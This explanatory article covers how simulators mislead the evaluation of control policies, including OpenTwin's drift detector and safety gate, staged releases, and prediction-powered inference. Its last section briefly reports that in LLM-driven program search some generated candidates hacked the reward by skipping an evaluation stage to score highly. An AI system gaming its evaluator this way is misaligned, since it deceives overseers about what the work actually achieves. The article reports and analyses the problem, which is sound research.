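| 85 | 200 ms | 117 ms |
| 88 | 500 ms | 133 ms |

A policy that runs the server close to its limit would look safe in the simulator after the second repair, but would fail badly if the first explanation were true. Comparing the simulator with measurements at two or more loads would show which explanation is right in this case, but in normal operation the operator can measure only the loads that happen to occur.

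### How OpenTwin finds its settings

Zhang and colleagues built OpenTwin, a digital twin for mobile networks that combines all these steps. It adjusts itself to the running network's measurements, monitors for drift, and adds a final check that approves or refuses each proposed action. It is meant for open radio access networks, where operators mix equipment from several companies and let outside developers supply the control programs, so no single company can test a control program and the network together.

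It starts by working out the simulator's settings from the measurements. Zhang and colleagues ran the simulator 300 times with known settings and trained a model to work backwards from the results. On runs that the model had not seen, its average errors included:

| Setting | Average error |
|---|---|
| Packet size | 4.4% |
| Bandwidth | 10.8% |
| Maximum speed of phones | 40.4% |
| Minimum speed of phones | 86.2% |
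| Buffer size | 146.6% |

A second model estimated buffer size more accurately, but its error was still 126.3%. The queues in these runs stayed far below the buffer's limit, so changing the limit had no effect on the measurements, and no method could have recovered the buffer size from these data.

OpenTwin then simulates the network with several candidate settings and keeps those that best match the measurements. This reduced the average mismatch from 18.9% to 10.3%, but it moved only about four of the eleven numerical settings closer to their true values and moved the rest further away. A better match was therefore weak evidence that the simulator represented the network accurately.

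Suppose the real buffer holds 100 packets and the simulated one holds 250. As long as the queue stays below 80 packets, both behave identically and comparisons show no difference. If a new policy lets the queue grow to 200, the simulator predicts a longer delay, while the real network starts losing packets. Training could easily produce such a policy, because delay is the only penalty for filling the larger buffer in the simulator.

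### Correcting the output as measurements arrive

The next stage adjusts the simulator's output and leaves its settings alone. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected value = a × simulated value + b

and OpenTwin updates a and b each time a new measurement arrives. It runs two methods for doing this. One gives older measurements gradually less weight, which suits slow changes in traffic. The other, a Kalman filter, adapts faster to sudden ones. OpenTwin blends the two results and shifts the blend towards whichever method has recently been more accurate. In 12 test runs, half of them with drift, the blend had an average error of 5.89%, compared with 8.72% and 10.59% for the two methods separately.

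Across networks of seven sizes, the median error was 14.4% to 34.9% with the inferred settings alone and 2.7% to 6.5% after the correction. At most sizes, the remaining error was no larger than the difference between two simulator runs with the same settings but different random numbers.

Zhang and colleagues also tried OpenTwin on separately written 5G software, which is a stronger test because the twin and the network share no code. In 12 runs without drift, the average errors for four measurements ranged from 0.2% to 4.9%. In eight runs with a traffic change, they ranged from about 10% to 20%. One run with an idle cell accounts for part of the increase, because dividing by a value close to zero produces a very large relative error.

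These single-digit errors measure how closely the twin matches a network under the actions already in use. A correction learned at one load can still fail at another, as in the queue example.

### How the drift detector accumulates evidence

OpenTwin combines the errors that remain after correction into one score, a weighted average in percent. It then standardises the score by subtracting the normal mean and dividing by the normal standard deviation. In the simulated tests, the mean was about 2.8% and the standard deviation about 1.4%, so a score of 5% gives a standardised deviation z of about 1.5.

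The detector multiplies its evidence for drift at each step by

exp(δ·z − δ²/2)

where δ is an assumed size of shift in standard deviations. The evidence starts at 1, and the alarm sounds when it reaches 1 divided by the error budget, the false-alarm probability that the operator will accept. With an assumed shift of 1 and a budget of 0.01, the threshold is 100. A deviation of 1.5 multiplies the evidence by exp(1.5 − 0.5), which is e, or about 2.72. After four such deviations in a row the evidence is 54.6, and after the fifth it is 148.4, so the alarm sounds at the fifth step. A deviation of zero would instead multiply the evidence by 0.61.

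The size of the real shift is unknown in advance, so OpenTwin tries several values of δ and takes a weighted average of the resulting evidence. If the network hasn't changed and the deviations are normally distributed, each multiplier averages 1, so the expected evidence stays at 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 1% chance that the evidence ever reaches 100, no matter how often the operator checks.

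An ordinary statistical test no longer guarantees its stated false-alarm rate when an operator checks it repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues compared detectors in trials of 5,000 measurements without drift, with a false-alarm limit of 5%. A standard test raised a false alarm in 4.8% of trials when they checked it once at the end, but in 51.2% when they checked it after every measurement. OpenTwin's detector raised one in 2.3% of trials under constant checking.

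This guarantee requires a reference period that represents normal operation. If that period was unusually calm, ordinary deviations might average 0.6 instead of 0. With δ = 1, the evidence would then typically grow by a factor of e^0.1 at each step and pass 100 after about 46 steps, even without drift. High deviations that cluster together cause a similar problem. Five independent deviations in a row would all exceed 1.5 about once in 750,000 tries, but a few minutes of congestion could easily produce five together. The theorem rules this out by assuming that deviations do not average above zero, even after a high one. Zhang and colleagues checked a related condition on one public recording, but another network might not satisfy it.

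A long quiet period can also delay detection. After 20 deviations of zero, the evidence for δ = 1 has fallen to e⁻¹⁰, and it then takes 15 deviations of 1.5, instead of five, to reach 100. Including smaller assumed shifts shortens this delay but does not remove it. The paper's basic limit on detection delay applies only to a change that occurs just after the detector restarts, and a later change can take longer to detect. Keeping the evidence from falling below 1 would speed up detection but invalidate the proof about false alarms.

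Large changes were still easy to detect. In the eight runs with a traffic change on the separate 5G software, the detector caught five of the planned changes and one accidental failure of the traffic generator, each within one measurement. It raised no alarm for the other three planned changes. One came while OpenTwin was already rebuilding the twin, and in the other two the correction adapted quickly enough to keep the score normal. Quick adaptation is good for following current measurements, but it can hide a real change from the detector and leave outdated settings in the simulator.

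### Approving an action only if its range is safe

When a control program proposes an action, such as putting a lightly used cell to sleep, OpenTwin predicts the resulting measurements and puts a range around the prediction. It allows the action only if the whole range is safe. In the simulated tests, safe meant that no cell was more than 50% loaded and that every phone kept a minimum signal quality.

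These predictions come from a simple formula because the controller must decide within one second, and the simulator takes about two minutes to simulate eight seconds of a network with four cells and six phones. In the formula, the sleeping cell's traffic moves to its least busy neighbour, with an allowance for a weaker signal. If an action moves no traffic, the formula predicts no change. The simulator therefore influences approvals only indirectly, and the safety of each decision depends mainly on the width of the range.

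OpenTwin adjusts that width q after every decision:

new q = max(0, q + γ·(miss − α))

Here miss is 1 if the actual result fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, α is the operator's error budget, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With a budget of 0.1 and γ equal to one percentage point, each miss widens the range by 0.9 points and each result inside the range narrows it by 0.1. These changes cancel out when one result in ten is a miss. The gate approves only ranges that are entirely safe, so an unsafe result after an approval is always a miss, and unsafe approvals can't be more frequent than misses. In the long run, misses stay within the budget even if the prediction formula is poor, but a poor formula leads to wider ranges and more refusals.

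Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on real radio hardware, with one base station connected by cable to one modem. They weakened the signal in steps and required a speed of at least 30 Mbit/s. With a range of 11%, the gate approved a step only if the predicted speed was at least 33.7 Mbit/s. It approved reductions of up to 30 decibels and refused those of 35 and 40. When they bypassed the gate, the speed fell below the 30 Mbit/s minimum at 40 decibels but stayed just above it at 35, so the gate had refused one safe action.

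Most of the other tests used simulation. The rate of false approvals stayed at or below a tenth of every budget from 0.05 to 0.30. In the worst drift scenario with a budget of 0.05, it was 0.0016. The gate also rejected many safe actions, which reduced the energy savings. In 210 longer tests with a budget of 0.30, the loosest tested, it admitted 47% of the safe actions and achieved about 40% of the energy saving possible with perfect foresight. In a separate drift scenario at that budget, it saved 6.1% of the energy, compared with 11.1% for a controller that took every proposed action, including the unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues calculated these savings with a standard model of a base station's power use rather than measuring them.

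The false-approval rate counts unsafe approvals as a share of all decisions, including refusals, so it understates the risk of acting on an approval. For example, if a gate makes 1,000 decisions and approves 100 actions, 8 of them unsafe, its false-approval rate is 0.8%, but 8% of its approvals are unsafe. In the 210 tests, 92.3% of approved actions were safe, so about one in 13 was unsafe.

The guarantee is also a long-run average. For a finite number of decisions T, the proof allows the share of misses to exceed the budget by

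(B + γ)/(γT)

where B is the largest error that the gate distinguishes. If B is 100 percentage points and γ is 1, this allowance is about 3.4 after 30 decisions, which guarantees nothing, and it falls to 0.1 after 1,000. Some of the drift tests had only 27 to 35 decisions, and there the ranges contained the actual result 84% to 85% of the time instead of the intended 90%. False approvals stayed rare because the gate had already refused most of the actions whose results fell outside the range. Even over many thousands of decisions, an average does not prevent unsafe approvals from clustering in a single evening, when a new kind of traffic appears.

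The gate also does not protect anything the operator left out of the definition of safety. Cell load and signal quality could both stay within their limits while users experience long delays or give up on their calls.

### Commands that the network never carried out

The tests on equipment from different suppliers revealed a more basic obstacle to monitoring, which is that acknowledgements did not always show whether a command had been carried out. In one widely used open-source 5G program, every handler for these control commands reported success without passing the command on to the scheduler, which divides radio capacity among users. With another supplier's software, the base station carried out the command, but the controller decoded the reply as a refusal because two versions of the protocol encode it differently. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked what the scheduler had actually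 done instead of relying on the acknowledgement.

The comparison loop needs the same precaution, because it must replay the actions that the real system took. Suppose a policy commands the network to halve one user's share of capacity, and the base station acknowledges the command but does not carry it out. Replaying the command makes the simulated user slower than the real one, so an accurate simulator appears wrong. If the operator then recalibrates it to match the measurements, the simulator will predict that such commands have no effect. A policy trained there is not penalised for issuing them, and could cause real harm once a software update makes them work.

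## Testing a policy's simulated gain during and after release

As in the queue examples, a simulator can match every measurement taken under the old policy and still be wrong about a new policy that loads machines or links more heavily. Studying the old measurements more closely may not help, because two systems that respond differently to the new policy can produce the same measurements under the old one.

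Suppose a scheduler decides which machine in a cluster runs each job, and at any moment the jobs need as much memory as 700 machines have. The old policy fills each machine's memory to 70%, so it uses 1,000 machines. In the simulator, a new policy fills them to 90% and needs only 778. The real cluster will match the simulator if jobs run just as fast on fuller machines. But if jobs on a machine more than 85% full slow each other down and take 30% longer, they also hold their memory 30% longer. Together they then need as much memory as 910 machines have, and the new policy uses 1,011 machines. The old policy fills machines only to 70%, so its logs would be the same in either case, and engineers can't tell from them whether the new policy would save 22% of the machines or use 1% more.

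Other evidence can sometimes show whether the simulated gain is real, such as a laboratory test of a nearly full machine, or a past power failure that pushed extra jobs onto the remaining machines. Otherwise the operator needs data from running the new policy. A gate like OpenTwin's checks each action before it happens, whereas a release test measures what the whole policy achieves.

### Shadow running and the first live traffic

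Shadow running requires the fewest resources of any stage. The new policy receives live observations, and the operator logs its choices without carrying them out. This reveals crashes, missing inputs and decisions that arrive too late. It also shows how often, and in which situations, the new policy disagrees with the current one, which indicates how far the old evidence still applies.

Shadow running shows a policy's choices but not their consequences, and it can misrepresent even the choices. Suppose the old scheduler stops filling machines at 70% of memory, and the new policy would put the next job, which needs 2%, on a machine already at 70%. The old scheduler sends the job elsewhere, so the machine is still at 70% when the next job arrives, and the shadow log again shows a choice that would lead to 72%. In service, ten such choices in a row would fill the machine to 90%, a level that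 never appears in the log.

The operator can then give the new policy a small share of the real work, say 10 of the 1,000 machines. If jobs slow down on machines that are 90% full, the slowdown should be obvious within hours. Rare failures are harder to rule out. A policy that handles 1,000 independent sessions without a failure could still fail in 0.3% of sessions (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean 3,000 failures a day on a service with a million daily sessions.

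A small trial also misses effects that appear only after full release. If a power fault shuts down a tenth of the cluster during the ten-machine trial, the other machines have plenty of room for the displaced jobs. After a full release on 778 machines, the same fault would leave 700 machines, all full, with no room for those jobs. Operators therefore usually raise the share of machines on the new policy in steps and decide in advance which results will make them return to the old one.

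### When users share capacity

A randomised comparison of the old and new policies may need years of viewing to detect a modest difference, as on Puffer. It also assumes that each user's result depends only on that user's own policy, which is false when users compete for the same capacity.

Suppose 20 video players share a congested 100 Mbit/s link. If all of them use the old policy, each gets 5 Mbit/s. The new policy requests data more aggressively, so a player that uses it gets 1.5 times the speed of a player that doesn't.

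| Players with the new policy | Their speed (Mbit/s) | Speed of the others (Mbit/s) | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | – | 5.0 | – |
| 1 of 20 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 50% |
| 10 of 20 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 20 of 20 | 5.0 | – | – |

The comparison shows a 50% gain whether one player or half of them have the new policy, yet releasing it to everyone gains nothing. Collecting more data would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. Because the measured gain stays the same as the share grows, an operator who watches only that number during a staged release will miss the problem. The operator could detect it by also tracking the speed of the players with the old policy, which falls from 5 to 4 Mbit/s.

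Sharing can also hide a real improvement. In the earlier queue example, a server with a capacity of 100 requests a second receives 80 and has a mean delay of 50 ms. Suppose a new caching policy cuts each user's requests by a tenth. If half the users have it, the server receives 76 requests a second and the mean delay falls to about 42 ms. All requests wait in the same queue, so the two groups have identical delays and the measured gain is zero. A full release would cut the delay to about 36 ms.

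### Whole regions and whole hours

The remedy is to give everyone who shares capacity the same policy. An operator can randomly assign a policy to each region, so that competing users are nearly always in the same group. The groups still affect each other somewhat if the regions share servers or long-distance links.

Comparing regions instead of users makes the sample much smaller, because each region counts as one observation. Suppose an operator assigns 10 regions to each policy, and the regions' results normally differ with a standard deviation of 8%. The 95% margin on the gain is then about ±7.5 percentage points, even with millions of users in every region. Subtracting each region's pre-release result removes the lasting differences between regions. If that reduces the standard deviation to 3%, the margin falls to ±2.8 points.

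The operator can also use regions to measure the contamination. It gives the new policy to nobody in some regions and to half the users in others, then compares users of the old policy across the two kinds of region. In the video example, these users would get 5 Mbit/s in regions without the new policy and 4 Mbit/s in the others. The difference is the bandwidth they lose to users of the new policy.

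Alternatively, the whole system can switch between policies every hour or every day, in random order so that one policy doesn't always get the evening peak. The main weakness is that effects carry over from one period to the next. If the old policy leaves 600 requests in the queue and the server can clear 20 more a second than arrive, the new policy spends its first 30 seconds clearing that backlog. Discarding the first minute of each period removes this effect, but not the effect of a customer who gives up on the service at three o'clock and is still absent at four, when the other policy is running. Regions are the better choice for slow reactions like that.

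### Keeping a group on the old policy

After a full release, the operator can no longer compare the new policy with the old one unless some users or regions stay on the old policy. Keeping such a group permanently lets the operator check whether the gain lasts as traffic changes and people adapt. Suppose the mean delay falls from 50 ms before the release to 40 ms a year later. If the group on the old policy now has a mean delay of 43 ms, most of the improvement came from something else, such as new hardware.

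On Puffer, even an unchanged Fugu stalled much less over the years, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited any new policy with part of that improvement.

If the new policy is 5% better, keeping 2% of users on the old one lowers average performance by only about 0.1%. But those users get worse service indefinitely, and engineers have to keep the old code working. Rotating users through the group spreads the burden more fairly, but makes slow changes in behaviour impossible to measure. The group also needs its own links and servers, because the new policy can affect its results if it shares them with everyone else.

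### Correcting many simulations with a few real runs

Live tests are slow and simulations are biased, but an operator can combine them. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a small random sample of situations with both a real and a simulated result to correct the average of a much larger simulated sample:

estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first sum covers the simulated results f for all N situations. The second covers the n pairs, where Y is the real result. This estimator has the same form as the doubly robust estimator, but its correction comes from running the new policy rather than from reweighting the old policy's logs.

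Suppose an operator's 28 clusters run for a total of about 20,000 hours in a month. In 200 of those hours, chosen at random beforehand, the operator runs each of two policies for half an hour and measures the gain. Afterwards the operator simulates both policies for all 20,000 hours, and the average simulated gain is 12%. In the 200 test hours, the simulated gain exceeded the measured gain by 7 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The corrected gain is 12 − 7 = 5%, and its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 10/√200, or about ±1.4 points. If the operator had picked this policy as the best of many simulated candidates, the correction would also account for the luck in that choice, because the real runs came later.

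More simulation would barely narrow the margin, which comes almost entirely from the 200 pairs. Halving it takes 800 pairs.

PPI isn't always better than ignoring the simulator. Suppose the measured gain varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 200 real measurements alone would then have a margin of ±2.8, so the simulator halves it. But if the measured gain varies by only 8 points, the real measurements alone give ±1.1, and adding the simulator makes the estimate less precise. What matters is the variance of the difference,

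Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results and ρ is the correlation between them. If the two standard deviations are equal, the simulator helps only when ρ is above 0.5.

The pairs also have to be a random sample. Suppose a third of all hours are busy, and the simulator overstates the gain by 15 points in busy hours and 3 points in quiet ones, for an average of 7 points. A cautious operator might try the new policy only in quiet hours. That would give a corrected gain of 9%, which is 4 points too high, and the small margin of error would make it look reliable.

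### What robot trials show about the method

Most of the practical evidence for PPI with simulators comes from robotics, where every real trial takes time and a person has to reset the objects afterwards. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied it to robot arms that pick up and place objects.

Researchers tested a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate on other objects. For each object, they paired the average score of five real attempts, scored from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, with the average of 100 simulated attempts. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real results alone. By the square-root rule, real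 tests alone would have needed about 82 objects to reach 0.16, which agrees with the reported saving of over 25%. This saving is useful, but the 60 objects still required 300 real attempts.

The other policy was π₀, a general-purpose robot model, which they adapted to the task and tested with objects in four starting positions. The correlation was 0.59 and the saving just over 20%. When they left out the hardest position, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulator was no help. Much of its apparent accuracy had evidently come from reproducing the difference in difficulty between that position and the rest. The same could happen with an operator's busy and quiet hours. A simulator that reproduces only the difference between them can make the estimate for the whole day more precise without helping to predict which busy hours will go badly.

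The method's guarantee requires the paired and unpaired situations to come from the same distribution, but here they did so only approximately. The 60 paired objects came from a collection of about 120 real ones, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated objects came from online libraries. Badithela and colleagues removed library objects with no real counterpart, but they acknowledge that no sufficiently large collection of matched real and digital objects exists.

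When the simulator predicts poorly, an engineer can also reduce its influence by subtracting only a fraction of its result in each pair and adding back the same fraction of the simulated average. With the ideal fraction, the variance from the pairs is σ_Y²(1 − ρ²), which is never larger than with real results alone. That fraction is hard to estimate from so few pairs. In a test where one simulator stood in for reality, Badithela and colleagues found that intervals from a method of this kind could contain the true value less often as the number of simulations grew.

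In robotics, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a version of PPI to combine real and simulated tests of delicate manipulation. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies which real trials to run when the budget allows only 100, choosing among camera angles, table heights and object positions. Choosing trials deliberately can reduce the number needed, but it biases the simple PPI estimate unless the weights change too. In the cluster example, an operator who takes half the pairs from busy hours would get an average overstatement of 9 points. Weighting busy hours at a third, their actual share, gives the correct 7.

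### Where the missing gain went

If the simulator overstated a gain by 7 points, the policy may have chosen badly, the system may have rejected its commands, or staff may have overruled it. The size of the gap doesn't show which of these happened. For example, if 1,000 decisions contribute equally to a simulated gain of 12% and people cancel 200 of them, the real gain is 9.6%, even if the simulator is right about everything else.

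Hoss and Klarmann (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics*, propose a way to keep these causes apart in factories. Dispatching means choosing which waiting job an idle machine should do next. For each decision, their software records four things separately:

- the job that the policy chose
- whether the factory's planning software accepted, rejected or changed the order
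- what physically happened on the machine
- any human intervention

It also saves the information that the policy had at the time. The policy caused the failure if that information already showed that the job was blocked, but the reporting delay caused it if the blockage was reported only later. Training on the failures without separating these cases would penalise the policy for both.

The software also cancels a decision if important new information arrives before the order takes effect. Hoss and Klarmann tested this in a simulation of a single machine with two fixed rules, earliest deadline first and shortest job first. The delay before new information reached the scheduler varied, and the scheduler had 0.85 time units between observing the factory and committing to a job. Lateness is the average over all jobs, weighted by priority.

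| Delay of news (time units) | Lateness without the software | Lateness with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 to 1.5 | 11.21 | 6.43 |
| 0.5 to 3.0 | 13.69 | 13.07 |

So cancelling decisions helps a great deal when news arrives in time, but hardly at all when it arrives late. The finding that the software does not reduce throughput is weaker than it looks. Jobs arrived every 8 time units on average and took 5.5, so the machine was idle almost a third of the time. Its throughput could hardly differ from the arrival rate of 0.125 jobs per time unit, and it was about 0.127 with and without the software. An engineer who tracked only throughput would have missed the improvement in lateness.

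Hoss and Klarmann also report that they could assign every disturbed decision to a cause. This was easy because their simulation had created the disturbances. Factory records may be incomplete or contradict each other, as the false acknowledgements in OpenTwin's tests suggest. No one has yet tested the idea in a real factory or with a learned policy.

These records should help explain a measured gain, not change how it is calculated. A fair comparison counts every decision under the policy that the operator assigned, including those that staff overruled. Staff probably overrule the worst decisions, so leaving them out would make the policy look better than it is.

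### Measuring whether the ranking is right

An operator choosing between policies may care less about the size of each gain than about their order. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. It counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, however much the two policies' real gains differ. Suppose four policies have real gains of 10%, 4%, 3% and 2%. One simulator swaps the first two and another swaps the middle two. Each orders five of the six pairs correctly, so τ is 0.67 for both. But choosing the top-ranked policy loses 6 percentage points of real gain with the first simulator and none with the second. The operator should therefore also calculate this loss, which is the real gain of the best policy minus that of the policy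 the simulator ranks first.

Real results are uncertain too, which limits what a ranking test can show. If each real gain has an independent margin of ±1.4 points, the margin on the difference between two policies is about ±2. The policies with gains of 4% and 3% are then too close to rank reliably, so it shouldn't count against the simulator if it reverses them. The problem is acute in robotics, where researchers typically compare policies on only 20 to 40 real trials. With 30 trials, a success rate near 50% has a margin of about ±18 points.

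Badithela and colleagues cite several comparisons in which simulated rankings of robot policies agreed well with real ones. Their own result of −0.05 is consistent with this because it concerns different attempts by the same policy. A simulator can show that one policy is better than another without predicting which objects either will drop, so it may be good enough for choosing a policy but useless for PPI.

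### Algorithms that AI writes and simulators score

Ranking errors matter more when software generates the candidates. In several recent systems, a large language model writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the model builds on the best ones in its next attempt. The result is often a readable rule instead of a neural network, but the search still favours programs that the evaluator overrates.

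Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the best-known example, a system that wrote a scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to VentureBeat, a simulator of those data centres, built from past workloads, evaluated the rule. Replaying workloads is probably safer than replaying network speeds, because a scheduler has little influence on which jobs people submit. The scheduler may still affect how long jobs take, as in the cluster that slowed down above 85%.

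Google DeepMind reports that the rule has been in use for more than a year and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. This is good evidence that a rule chosen in a simulator can be useful in practice. The sim-to-real gap can't be calculated from the announcement, which includes no simulated gain to compare with the 0.7%, no margin of error and no description of how the company measured the result. An effect this small is hard to measure. In the regional comparison above, narrowing the margin of error from ±2.8 to ±0.7 points would take 320 regions instead of 20.

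Google DeepMind's later report, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), has the same limitation. It describes a rule for Spanner, Google's distributed database, that cut write amplification by 20%. Write amplification is the amount of data physically written for each unit a user asks to store. The report doesn't mention the effect on reading speed, which can suffer when a database postpones reorganising its files to save writes. AlphaEvolve has since become generally available, and InfoQ (2026) quotes the software company JetBrains as saying that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

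Independent researchers have been more open about how such searches go wrong. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, on a range of problems in computer systems. When it evolved code to detect failures in groups of AI agents, some candidates engaged in reward hacking, skipping a stage of the evaluation and scoring highly without doing the whole task. In another problem, scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines that may disappear at short notice, rules tested on a single pattern of availability overfitted to it and did worse on other patterns.

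In their database example, OpenEvolve found an order of transactions that finished a simulated batch in 34% less time than the best existing method when the whole batch was known in advance. The simulator's fidelity is limited because it assumes that every operation takes one unit of time, whereas in a real database one operation might take 1 ms and another 10 ms. The simulator would therefore score an order that avoids two 1 ms waits above one that avoids a single 10 ms wait, although avoiding the long wait saves five times as much time. Someone would need to run the schedule on a real database to find out whether the 34% reduction holds there.

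The formula for the score can be just as important. In another task, OpenEvolve improved a rule that rearranges a table before a language model reads it row by row. The model can reuse its earlier work when consecutive rows begin with the same text, so the score was

0.5 × H + 0.5/(1 + t)

where H is the share of text that the model can reuse and t is the rule's own running time. If t is in seconds, cutting it from 1 to 0.1 is worth as much as raising H by 41 percentage points. That could be a terrible trade, since the language model's work normally takes far longer than the rearranging. As it happened, the search found a rule that was three times as fast with about the same H, so it did not exploit the weakness.

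Cheng and colleagues recommend varied workloads, several separate measures of quality and tests designed to catch cheating. They suggest a cascade of evaluators, from a simple cost formula through simulators and emulators to the real system, so that only promising candidates reach the expensive stages. This saves a lot of money, but a crude early stage can permanently reject a good policy, as ordinary replay would have done with the retuned BOLA1. They also suggest letting the same search improve the simulator until its latency and throughput match the real system's. Unless the measurements from the real system include the new policy, the improved simulator could still match either of the two clusters at the start of this section.

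The follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers ten tasks and three search systems, and concludes that solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators". One task was congestion control in a data centre, where the score rewarded high throughput and short queues. The best rule cut queue length by 49% at similar throughput. The search ran for 100 rounds, which took about an hour and cost at most $15.
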